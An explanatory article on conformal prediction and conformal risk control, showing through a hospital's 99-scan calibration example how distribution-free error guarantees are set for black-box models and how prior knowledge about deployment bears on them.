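# Performance guarantees for black-box models and how they can use prior knowledge about deployment

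## What does it mean to guarantee the performance of a model that cannot be inspected?

A performance guarantee for a machine-learning model is a proved limit on how much error the model will make in use. Such a limit follows from the design of some engineered systems, but seldom from the design of a deep neural network. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) observe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that modern learning algorithms have generally proved hard to analyse directly. Statisticians therefore treat the network as a black box, meaning a model whose outputs they can observe but whose workings and training they do not know or do not use. They derive the limit from the model's errors on a sample of test cases.

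Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads scans and returns a list of possible diagnoses for each one. The hospital has 99 scans whose correct diagnoses it already knows, and it will let the list miss the true diagnosis in at most 10% of cases. The vendor does not disclose the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) or its training data. The hospital has to decide whether to use the model, and how cautiously to set it, without inspecting it.

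Buyers of medical AI are often in roughly this position. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023, about three quarters of them for radiology. Of these summaries, 53.3% gave no sample size and 95.5% gave no demographic description of the people studied. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found both sensitivity (the share of sick patients a device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) reported for only 29.2% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. General-purpose models are no better documented. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores their developers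 out of 100. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque areas.

Fuller disclosure would help, but it would not settle the hospital's question, because a model's error rate depends partly on the hospital. Awais and Rehman (2026) argue in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* that performance varies with local scanners, imaging protocols, disease prevalence and patients, so results from a published study may not carry over. They write that a hospital is expected to test the model on local cases and may sometimes adjust its operating threshold, but that retraining almost always requires the vendor and a regulatory review. The hospital therefore has some labelled scans and perhaps a threshold it can adjust, which is about all that the guarantees discussed here need.

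### Loss, risk and the threshold

The loss is a number that measures the harm done in one case. For the scan model, the simplest loss is 1 when the list omits the true diagnosis and 0 when it includes it. A loss can also take values in between. For images of gut polyps, *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses the fraction of polyp pixels that the model failed to mark, so missing half of a polyp gives a loss of 0.5. The loss bound B is the largest loss that a single case can have, which is 1 in both examples. The team must know B in advance, because a sample of 99 scans cannot rule out a far larger loss on the hundredth.

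Risk is the average loss over the deployment distribution, which is the whole population of scans the model will be used on. When the loss is either 0 or 1, the risk is the share of patients whose true diagnosis is missing from the list. The hospital's 10% is the target risk, written α. Nobody can observe the risk directly, so the hospital has to rely on the 99 scans for evidence about it.

The adjustable setting is the threshold, λ. Suppose the model gives each diagnosis a score between 0 and 1, and the list contains every diagnosis that scores at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0.3 a diagnosis needs a score of at least 0.7 to be included, and at λ = 0.95 a score of 0.05 is enough. At λ = 1 the list contains every diagnosis in the catalogue, so it never misses the correct one but is no use to the doctor. Low risk is therefore easy to achieve on its own. Keeping the list short as well is harder, and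 real systems do not always manage it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested lists of possible cell diagnoses from three deep-learning models and found that the lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

The calibration set is the n = 99 labelled scans on which the hospital computes its guarantee. These scans are kept out of training because a model can fit its training cases closely and still do badly on new ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests reserving a moderate number of cases, for example 500, so 99 is a small set, though not an unrealistic one for a single department. Awais and Rehman point out that reference diagnoses can be imperfect, delayed or subjective, so any limit the hospital derives is strictly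 a limit on disagreement with its own labels.

### What "distribution-free" covers

The hospital can use 99 old scans to draw conclusions about the next patient only if the old and new cases are alike in the right way. The usual requirement is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. If the hospital shuffled the next scan in among the 99, it would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives two common ways to meet this requirement. The cases may be independent draws from one distribution, or someone may have picked them at random, without replacement, from a finite collection such as the hospital's archive.

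Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, show this with coin tosses. Averaging two distributions under which the tosses are independent usually gives one under which they are exchangeable but no longer independent. Similarly, the hospital might not know whether it has received a software release that misses 5% of diagnoses or one that misses 20%. Every miss makes the worse release more likely, and therefore further misses more likely, so the cases are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because the order of the scans carries no information. Exchangeability fails if the calibration scans all come from an old scanner and the next patients all go through a new one, because the order then matters.

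A limit is distribution-free when it holds for any data distribution, given exchangeable or independent cases. The limit on misses holds whether the disease is rare or common and whether the model's scores are excellent or worthless, though a bad model needs longer lists to meet it. According to the textbook, such limits also hold at any sample size, whereas many classical results become accurate only as the sample grows. The term "distribution-free" is a slight overstatement, because the team must still assume exchangeability and, for losses on a general scale, supply B.

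### Two meanings of probability

A promise such as "with 95% probability, the risk is at most 10%" can mean two quite different things.

In the frequentist reading, probability is the long-run frequency with which a procedure gives a certain result. Suppose the hospital fixes λ beforehand and decides to use the model only if the lists miss at most 4 of the 99 diagnoses. If the scans are independent draws and the true risk is exactly 10%, the binomial formula gives a 2.5% chance of so few misses, and a smaller chance if the risk is higher. So the rule would accept a model with a risk of 10% or more in at most 2.5% of the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. A rule that allowed 5 misses would accept such a model in up to 6.1% of them. The hospital's confidence level, β, is the probability it requires of staying within the target. At β = 95%, only the first rule is strict enough.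 The hospital can work this out before anyone has looked at a scan and without any opinion about the model.

In the Bayesian reading, probability measures how strongly to believe a claim. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world before seeing the data, and updates it with the sample to get a posterior. Suppose the lists miss 7 of the 99 diagnoses, so the model fails the frequentist rule. A Bayesian whose prior treats every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely assigns a 79% probability to the risk being within the target. A colleague who also knows that an earlier version missed 4 of 100 comparable scans, and gives those scans as much weight as the new data, assigns 98%.

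The two Bayesians have seen the same 99 scans, so the gap between 79% and 98% comes entirely from the prior. That prior is useful only if the old version is a good guide to the new one. If the vendor has since rebuilt the model, the 98% is falsely reassuring, and nobody could tell from the calculation alone.

Bayesians also object that a frequentist guarantee describes hypothetical repetitions rather than the case at hand. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes on an astronaut about to leave for Mars. Jaynes doubted that the astronaut would take much comfort from 95% confidence about the average life of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft, because he wants to know the probability that his own will last. The hospital is in a similar position. It has one calibration set and will deploy one model, so a statement about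 the other calibration sets it might have drawn only indirectly addresses how that model will perform.

### What a team may know about deployment

A team may have knowledge beyond its calibration set, such as the earlier version's record. There are at least five kinds of such knowledge, and some are much more reliable than others.

- The worst possible loss. With a loss of 0 or 1 this is certain by definition. If the loss is days of delayed treatment, someone has to argue for a ceiling, and a needlessly high one can loosen the limit.
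- The mix of inputs. A hospital may know that emergency scans make up 10% of its calibration set but will make up 30% of next year's work. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) describes two forms in which a statistician can use such a fact: the distribution of inputs at deployment, or the ratio of each input's frequency there to its frequency in the calibration data. For emergency scans that ratio is 3.
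- The subgroups served. Awais and Rehman warn that aggregate accuracy can hide poor results in groups defined by age, sex, race or scanner access. If nine scans in ten come from adults, with 5% missed, and the tenth comes from a child, with 50% missed, the overall risk is 9.5%. The model meets the hospital's target while failing half of the children. A Bayesian can give each group its own starting point, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) does with a separate prior for every subgroup.
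- The record of earlier versions. Most medical devices have some ancestry on file. In 2024, 159 of the AI devices that Almarie and colleagues studied took the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer argues that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and 97.5% of them named such a predecessor. But only 64.5% of the distinct predecessors used machine learning at all, so a family tree is not always a record of comparable errors.
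- The form of the loss distribution. Some of this is certain: lengthening the list can never turn a hit into a miss, so the loss cannot rise with λ. A belief that severe failures are rare is much shakier. A failure that strikes one scan in 200 would leave no trace in 61% of calibration sets of 99.

A method that ignores prior knowledge about deployment may give a looser guarantee than the evidence supports. It may also guarantee only average performance, which can be good even when the model harms a particular group.

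Snell and Griffiths criticize conformal prediction, the standard family of distribution-free methods, which sets the threshold from a model's errors on the calibration set. They argue that because these methods rest on frequentist probability, it is difficult to use prior knowledge about a particular model or the situation in which people will use it, even where that knowledge would justify a tighter guarantee. They propose a replacement based on Bayesian quadrature, a technique that treats an average as an integral with an uncertain value.

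Leading authors on conformal prediction say their methods do use prior knowledge. Angelopoulos and Bates wrote in 2021 that the conformity score, a number for how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output, incorporates almost everything the user knows about the problem. The later textbook has a chapter on working prior knowledge about the data distribution into the procedure. These statements do not fully answer the complaint, because a better score gives the hospital shorter lists at the same 10% target but does not let it count the earlier version's 100 scans as evidence that the new model meets that target. The dispute is therefore about which of the five kinds of knowledge can tighten the limit itself, and whether the limit still holds when that knowledge is wrong.

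## How does conformal calibration limit a model's average error?

Split conformal prediction, the version of conformal prediction that practitioners use most, keeps the calibration cases separate from the training cases. It applies when an answer is either right or wrong, such as a list of possible diagnoses that either includes the true diagnosis or omits it. A later generalisation, conformal risk control, also covers partial errors, such as missing half of a polyp.

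### Setting the threshold from 99 scans

The hospital first needs a conformity score for each diagnosis. A simple choice is 1 minus the model's score for that diagnosis, so if the model gives pneumonia 0.8, pneumonia's conformity score is 0.2. The list at threshold λ contains every diagnosis with a conformity score of at most λ. The procedure has four steps.

1. For each of the 99 calibration scans, compute the conformity score of the correct diagnosis.
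2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For each new patient, return every diagnosis whose conformity score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. Each list then contains every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 0.15. If no two scores are equal, the lists omit the true diagnosis for the 9 calibration scans with the highest scores.

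### The rank argument

The next patient's list contains the true diagnosis exactly when the conformity score of that diagnosis is at or below the threshold. The hospital doesn't know this score in advance because it doesn't know the diagnosis, but it can work out how likely the score is to be at or below the threshold.

*Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) proves the guarantee by treating the data as if they arose in two stages. In the hospital's case, the first stage produces 100 scans in no particular order. The second stage shuffles them, and the last scan belongs to the new patient. Exchangeability makes all the orders equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100 (the largest). It lies at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when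 its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. The list therefore misses the true diagnosis with a probability of exactly 10%.

Ties can only raise the probability that the list includes the true diagnosis, because the list includes every diagnosis that scores exactly at the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that, without ties, this probability exceeds the required 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point for the hospital.

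The n + 1 in the third step counts the new patient as one of the cases. A more obvious rule would be to choose the smallest threshold at which the lists miss at most 10% of the calibration diagnoses. The rank argument gives the chance that each rule misses the next diagnosis, if no scores are tied:

| Calibration cases | Threshold under the obvious rule | Chance of a miss | Threshold under the conformal rule | Chance of a miss |
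|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5th smallest | 16.7% | none: return everything | 0% |
| 9 | 9th smallest | 10.0% | 9th smallest | 10.0% |
| 20 | 18th smallest | 14.3% | 19th smallest | 9.5% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 10.0% | 90th smallest | 10.0% |
| 100 | 90th smallest | 10.9% | 91st smallest | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 900th smallest | 10.1% | 901st smallest | 10.0% |

The two rules agree at 99 cases. With other numbers of cases, the obvious rule can exceed the target, and the excess is largest in small samples.

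With 5 cases, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the 6th smallest score, which does not exist. The threshold is then infinite by convention, and every list contains the whole catalogue. To avoid this, n + 1 must be at least 1/α, so a 10% target needs at least 9 cases and a 1% target at least 99. The hospital has just enough scans for a 1% target, but its threshold would be the highest of its 99 scores, so a single odd scan could make every list long. A 0.5% target would need 199 scans.

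### What the model has to do with it

The proof assumes nothing about the model except that it was built without the calibration scans. A bad model therefore still has the guarantee, but its lists are long. Suppose the catalogue has 200 diagnoses and the model gives each a random number between 0 and 1. The 90th smallest of 99 random numbers is 0.9 on average, so the average list contains 180 of the 200 diagnoses. These lists miss the true diagnosis 10% of the time, which meets the guarantee, but they rule out too few diagnoses to be of much use to the doctor.

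The separation between model and calibration set is easy to break by accident. Suppose the hospital tries two vendors' models on its 99 scans, keeps the one with fewer errors and calibrates it on the same scans. This kind of choice voids the guarantee, and explaining why is an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The model was chosen for its low error on these particular scans, so the next patient's scan is no longer interchangeable with them. The hospital should choose the model using other scans, or using some of the 99 and then leaving those out of the calibration.

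Full conformal prediction, the older form of the method, needs no separate calibration set. It adds the new case to the data with a provisional answer, retrains the model, checks how well that answer fits, and repeats this for every possible answer. This uses all the data for both training and calibration, but the repeated retraining takes a lot of computation. A buyer that cannot retrain the vendor's model cannot use this form.

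### Where the method came from

*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) traces conformal prediction to Vovk's work as a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow in the 1980s, when he studied how exchangeable sequences differ from independent draws. About ten years later he met the computer scientists Alex Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik. The three published an early version of the method in *Learning by Transduction*, a 1998 paper that they posted online in 2013. It attached a measure of evidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a type of classifier for which no practical estimates of accuracy were then known.

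These early methods repeated all their computations for every test case. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data, so that the model needs training only once. They tested the method on Boston house prices. In each of 100 splits, they trained on 382 houses, calibrated on 99 and predicted a price range for the remaining 25. At the 90% level, the ranges contained the true price in 93.6% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the regression method and the conformity score.

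These success rates are above the required minimum, but they should be closer to 90%, the average that the rank argument gives without ties. With one regression method, the success rate was 97.7% at the 90% level and 97.2% at the 95% level. The wider range always contains the narrower one, so its success rate can't be lower if both figures come from the same splits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how closely the method meets its target, and the case for the guarantee rests on the proof.

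A later theoretical result suggests that conformal prediction wastes little information by assuming only exchangeability rather than independent draws. As Vovk restates it, a theorem by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman shows that any prediction method that is valid for all independent draws can be turned into a conformal one with little loss of efficiency. If so, no other distribution-free method will give the hospital much shorter lists at the same 10% target. To get them, it would need a better model, a better conformity score or an assumption about the data.

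### From misses to partial errors

Split conformal prediction treats every error as total. That suits the list of diagnoses, but for a model that outlines polyps it would count one missed pixel as a failure. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to any loss that has a known upper bound B and never rises as λ rises. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ. The rule is to use the smallest λ for which

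(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold satisfies this, the team uses the most cautious setting, at which the loss must never exceed α. In the diagnosis example, that setting is λ = 1, where the loss is 0.

The B in the sum stands in for the unknown loss on the next case. With 99 cases, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the 99 losses can total at most 9. For the diagnosis lists, this allows at most 9 misses, which gives the 90th smallest score again. Split conformal prediction is therefore a special case of the rule. For the polyp images, the model may miss an average of at most 9/99, or 9.1%, of the polyp area per calibration image.

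Under this rule, a needlessly high bound B leaves less room for observed losses. Suppose the loss is days of delayed treatment and the hospital accepts an average of one day. The 99 observed delays plus B may then total at most 100 days. If no delay can exceed 10 days, the observed delays may total up to 90 days. If the hospital can only rule out delays of more than 60 days, they may total up to 40. With a bound above 100 days, no threshold passes, however good the model is.

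The proof compares the hospital's threshold, λ̂, with a threshold λ* that the hospital could choose only if it already knew the next patient's loss. The threshold λ* is the smallest one at which the average loss over all 100 cases, including the next patient, is at most α.

1. The value of λ* does not depend on the order of the 100 cases. By exchangeability, the next patient's expected loss at λ* is therefore the same as that of any other case, and it is at most α.
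2. λ̂ is never lower than λ*. The next patient's loss cannot exceed B, so any threshold that satisfies the rule with B in the sum also satisfies it with the true loss in its place.
3. The loss never rises with λ, so the next patient's loss at λ̂ is no greater than at λ*. Its expected value is therefore also at most α.

The expected loss also stays close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) if the cases are independent and their losses are never negative and have no jump at any threshold fixed in advance. With 99 cases and a 10% target, the expected loss is between 8% and 10%.

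"Conformal Risk Control" tested the rule on images of gut polyps from five public datasets, using an existing segmentation model, PraNet. It calibrated on 1,000 images with a target of 10% and measured the share of polyp area the model missed on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits the average was 9.87%, inside the range of 9.8% to 10% that the theory gives for this sample size. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. In three further tasks, on image labelling, image classification and question answering, the averages were also just under their targets.

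This is a good check of the mathematics and the code, but it is less informative about performance in hospitals because a random split makes the calibration and test images exchangeable. Future patients may not be exchangeable with past ones, although weighted versions of the rule can correct for some known changes.

### Losses that can rise with caution

The third step of the proof fails if a more cautious threshold can make the loss worse. Suppose the hospital wants to limit the share of marked pixels that are healthy. Marking more pixels can raise or lower that share, depending on the image. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail almost completely for such losses, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B. They repair this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the threshold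 may be far too cautious unless the original loss already fell almost steadily as the threshold became more cautious.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the average loss stays near the target if the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one case from the data hardly changes the loss at the threshold it selects. If nothing is known about the loss except that it lies between 0 and 1, his general bound for 99 cases and a grid of 101 possible thresholds allows the average loss to exceed the target by about 23 percentage points, so a 10% target guarantees only about 33%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds an excess that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and confirms that it disappears when the loss never rises with λ and the most cautious setting is always safe.

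Real losses can behave much better than these worst cases. For the share of wrongly marked pixels in polyp images, Angelopoulos estimated the excess at 0.007 percentage points with 500 calibration images. He got this figure by resampling the calibration data, and he leaves a proof that such estimates are reliable to future work. A hospital that relied on one would have good evidence that the excess is small, but not a strict guarantee. In the diagnosis example, the hospital doesn't need such an estimate to have a strict guarantee, because it already knows that the loss can only fall as λ rises.

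### Training a model for the threshold it will get

Calibration after training doesn't change the model. If the model separates polyps from healthy tissue poorly, calibration can reduce the amount of polyp tissue missed only by marking more healthy tissue too. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) addresses this by including the calibration step in training.

The method splits each small batch of training images in two. It uses the first half as a calibration set to determine a threshold by the usual rule, and the second half to measure the false positives at that threshold, meaning healthy pixels marked as polyp. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the false positives, accounting for how the adjustment also moves the threshold. This movement is easy to compute because the threshold always equals the model's output at one particular pixel. After training, the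 method discards these thresholds and calibrates the finished model on fresh images. The guarantee comes entirely from this final calibration, so it holds even if training fails to reduce the false positives.

The method builds on conformal training, which shortens lists of answers in a similar way. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025), Stutz and colleagues first proposed conformal training in 2021, and a central difficulty has been that the length of a list changes in whole steps. Developers therefore have to train on a smooth approximation, which may not reflect the true length well. Yeh and colleagues likewise use a smooth approximation to the number of false positives.

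They fine-tuned PraNet on polyp images for targets of 1%, 5% and 10% of polyp area missed, and repeated each test on ten random splits of the data. Plain calibration met the targets, but at the 1% target it marked up to 80% of the healthy pixels as polyp. Ordinary fine-tuning before calibration led to a similarly high false-positive rate. Conformal risk training met the same targets and reduced the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average. The theorem covers only the missed polyp area, and the reduction in false positives was measured on only one kind of image. The hospital could not do this training without the model's weights, but the vendor could, and the hospital would then calibrate the trained model on its own 99 scans.

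Yeh and colleagues also extend risk control from the average loss to the average over the worst cases (conditional value-at-risk). The average loss can be 10% even if the model misses the whole polyp in one image in ten, and a 10% limit on the average over the worst tenth would rule that out. This limit needs far more data than a limit on the overall average. With 99 calibration images and B = 1, their rule can guarantee it only at a threshold where the model misses no polyp pixels in any of those images.

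### What the 10% is an average of

All these methods guarantee that E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, where Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) is the loss on the next case at the threshold λ̂ computed from the calibration set. The expected value E averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the next case. For example, if α = 0.1 and 1,000 hospitals each draw 99 scans from the same population, compute their own threshold and then read one new scan, the expected number of lists that omit the true diagnosis is at most 100.

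Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. It limits the average risk across the 1,000 hospitals, not the risk at any one of them. A hospital whose 99 scans happen to be easy will set its threshold too low and may miss more than 10% of its later patients, while other hospitals miss fewer. The guarantee also doesn't limit the risk for a subgroup such as children, because it averages over patients as well as hospitals.

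## How often will a single deployment exceed the promised limit?

A hospital needs a calibration-conditional guarantee to limit how often a single deployment exceeds the target. Let λ̂ be the threshold the hospital computes, and let R(λ̂) be the risk at that threshold. For the diagnosis lists, this risk is their miss rate on future patients. The marginal guarantee is E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α, and the calibration-conditional guarantee is P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ β.

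### How miss rates vary between calibration sets

A short argument gives the exact distribution of the miss rate for split conformal prediction. It assumes that the scans are independent draws and that the conformity scores are continuous, so no two are equal.

1. Let F(s) be the probability that a new patient's correct diagnosis has a conformity score of at most s. Replace each calibration score S with F(S). The new values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data.
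2. Coverage is the share of future patients whose list contains the true diagnosis. If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, coverage is F of that score, which is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers.
3. The k-th smallest number is at most u exactly when at least k of the n numbers are at most u. The binomial formula gives the probability of this, and differentiating it gives a density proportional to uᵏ⁻¹(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

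The mean of this distribution is k/(n + 1). The hospital uses the 90th smallest of 99 scores, so its coverage follows Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 90%, as the marginal guarantee requires. But the probability that coverage falls below 90% is 46%, so if 1,000 hospitals each calibrate on their own 99 scans, about 464 will miss more than 10% of diagnoses. Nine hospitals in ten will have a miss rate between 5.6% and 15.3%, and one in twenty will have a miss rate above 15.3%.

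A larger calibration set shrinks the excess but hardly changes how often it happens. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a 48% probability of exceeding a 10% target with 500 calibration cases. The standard deviation of the miss rate falls from 3.0 percentage points with 99 cases to 1.3 with 500 and 0.9 with 1,000.

Ties between scores don't weaken the guarantee, because Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that the Beta distribution then becomes a lower bound on coverage. The result doesn't strictly need independence either. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of coverage on a finite batch of future cases when the data are only exchangeable. In the hospital's next 100 scans, the number of misses averages 10 with a standard deviation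 of 4.2. The standard deviation would be 3.0 if the risk were exactly 10%, so uncertainty about the threshold adds noticeably to the variation from chance.

The variation matters most when a team splits a small dataset further. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) give the example of an engineer who wants a separate error limit for each region of an aircraft but has few of the costly simulations for some regions. They argue that a guarantee about average coverage loses much of its relevance with so little data, and propose a guarantee about the coverage of a single predictor instead.

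### Buying confidence with longer lists

The hospital can use a higher calibration score as its threshold. The Beta distribution gives the effect of each choice:

| Threshold, out of 99 scores | Average miss rate | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90th smallest | 10% | 46% |
| 92nd smallest | 8% | 22% |
| 93rd smallest | 7% | 12% |
| 94th smallest | 6% | 6.1% |
| 95th smallest | 5% | 2.5% |
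| 96th smallest | 4% | 0.8% |

For a confidence level of 95%, the hospital needs the 95th smallest score. It then misses 5% of diagnoses on average, half of what it was willing to accept, and its lists are longer. With the worthless model that scores 200 diagnoses at random, the average list would grow from 180 to 190 diagnoses. With a good model, the increase depends on how many wrong diagnoses have conformity scores between the two thresholds.

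The 95% rule allows fewer calibration misses than the marginal rule, but the proportional difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 scans, the limit falls from 99 misses to 84, a drop of about 15%, compared with about 56% for the drop from 9 to 4 with the smaller set.

### Tolerance regions

This result is much older than conformal prediction. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks studied how large a sample must be to set tolerance limits, which contain a given share of a population. For example, a manufacturer might measure 99 parts and want a range that contains at least 90% of all future parts. Wilks took the limits directly from the sorted measurements.

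Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, connected this work to split conformal prediction, which until then was known only to control the average error rate. Once the model is trained, each calibration scan has a single conformity score, so Wilks's method for a sample of numbers applies directly. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses the same connection to derive the distribution of coverage. Classical statistics already distinguished the two guarantees as two kinds of tolerance region, one that contains the required share of the population on average and one that contains it with a stated probability.

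Vovk also tried the method on a public collection of 4,601 emails, some of them spam. He calibrated a classifier on 999 emails with a 5% target and tested it on 1,000 others, using eight random splits. The error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%, and six of the eight were above 5%. The Beta distribution gives the true error rate a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and measuring it on only 1,000 emails adds sampling error of about the same size. Even allowing for both, 7.7% is rather high, but Vovk reports that other random splits usually gave fewer errors. He concludes only that the results do not grossly violate the theory.

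The guarantee depends on keeping the calibration cases separate from training. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) reported that no comparable finite-sample result was known for any other distribution-free method. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, adds that full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate answer, cannot provide this guarantee without stronger assumptions. Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training, but it allows a guarantee about the individual deployment.

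### Risk-controlling prediction sets

The Beta distribution applies to errors that either happen or do not. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the calibration-conditional guarantee to any loss that never rises as λ increases, such as the fraction of a polyp that the model misses.

1. For each threshold λ, compute an upper confidence bound R⁺(λ) from the calibration losses. For any one threshold fixed in advance, this bound must be at least as high as the true risk with probability β.
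2. Choose the smallest λ such that the bound is below α at that threshold and at every more cautious one.

The second step looks suspect because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the hospital searches through many thresholds for one whose bound looks good. A search like this normally finds bounds that look good only by chance.

Because of monotonicity, the bound has to hold at only one threshold, however many the hospital searches. That threshold is λ*, the smallest at which the true risk is at most α. The hospital doesn't know λ*, but it is a fixed number that does not depend on the calibration set. If the risk varies continuously with λ, it is exactly α at λ*. Suppose the hospital picks a threshold λ̂ at which the true risk exceeds α. Since risk never rises with λ, λ̂ must be lower than λ*. By the second step, the bound is below α at every threshold above λ̂, including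 λ*. The bound at λ* is therefore below the true risk there, and this happens with probability at most 1 − β. Bates and colleagues note that minor changes remove the need for continuity.

The argument also requires the hospital to fix α before it looks at the data, because λ* depends on α. A hospital might prefer to see how list length varies with the miss rate before it chooses α. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) allows this for monotone losses by using bounds that hold at all thresholds at once. These bounds can be loose in small samples. With 99 scans and 95% confidence, one standard inequality of this kind, which Duchi uses in a proof, would add 13.6 percentage points to the observed miss rate.

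### How tight is the upper bound?

The result depends heavily on which upper confidence bound the hospital uses. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded, independent losses can stray from its true mean. For losses between 0 and 1 it is

R⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/(1 − β)) / (2n) ),

where R̂(λ) is the average calibration loss. With 99 scans and β = 95%, the added margin is 12.3 percentage points. The bound therefore exceeds 10% even if the lists miss nothing at all, and the hospital could certify no useful threshold. It would need at least 150 scans without a miss.

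The Clopper–Pearson bound applies when the loss is either 0 or 1. If the lists miss x of the n diagnoses, the bound is the largest risk R for which

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ x) ≥ 1 − β.

In other words, it rules out every risk that would produce so few misses less than 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality also has a tighter version, which comes closer to this exact calculation. The three bounds for 99 scans at 95% confidence are:

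| Misses | Observed rate | Simple Hoeffding | Tighter Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 16.3% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 21.4% | 17.8% | 15.3% |

With the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, the hospital can accept 4 misses but not 5, for which the bound is 10.3%. This again gives the 95th smallest score. The simple Hoeffding bound is still stricter in larger samples, allowing 61 misses in 1,000 scans where the Clopper–Pearson bound allows 84.

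Duchi derives a margin that accounts for how small α is, since rare events vary less than common ones. With 1,000 scans, this margin is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for the simple Hoeffding margin, but with 99 scans it is 12.4 points, slightly wider than Hoeffding's. There is little reason to use either margin for a yes-or-no loss, and Bates and colleagues recommend always using the exact binomial calculation in that case.

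The binomial formula doesn't apply to partial losses, so Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which works like a series of bets. To test whether the risk could be R, an imaginary gambler bets before each calibration case that the loss will be below R. If the true risk is R, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount. Reaching it is therefore good evidence that the risk is below R. The bound is the lowest R at which this happens. It is tighter when the losses vary little, because the gambler then wins faster. In simulations with partial losses, it was tighter than the Hoeffding-type bounds.

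Many analysts would instead use the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed average. The resulting bound is not guaranteed to hold in finite samples. If the lists miss none of the 99 diagnoses, the estimated standard error is zero and the approximation gives an upper bound of 0% on the risk, while the exact bound is 3.0%. Bates and colleagues found in simulations that the approximation often failed to reach its stated confidence when the true risk was small. They still used it in a test on protein structures, because they had only 35 calibration cases and considered the strict bounds "hopelessly conservative". The risk stayed close to the target, though not strictly within it. As a rule of thumb, they suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a 10% target and more for stricter targets, so that the bound lies within about a tenth of the true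 risk.

### Testing thresholds one at a time

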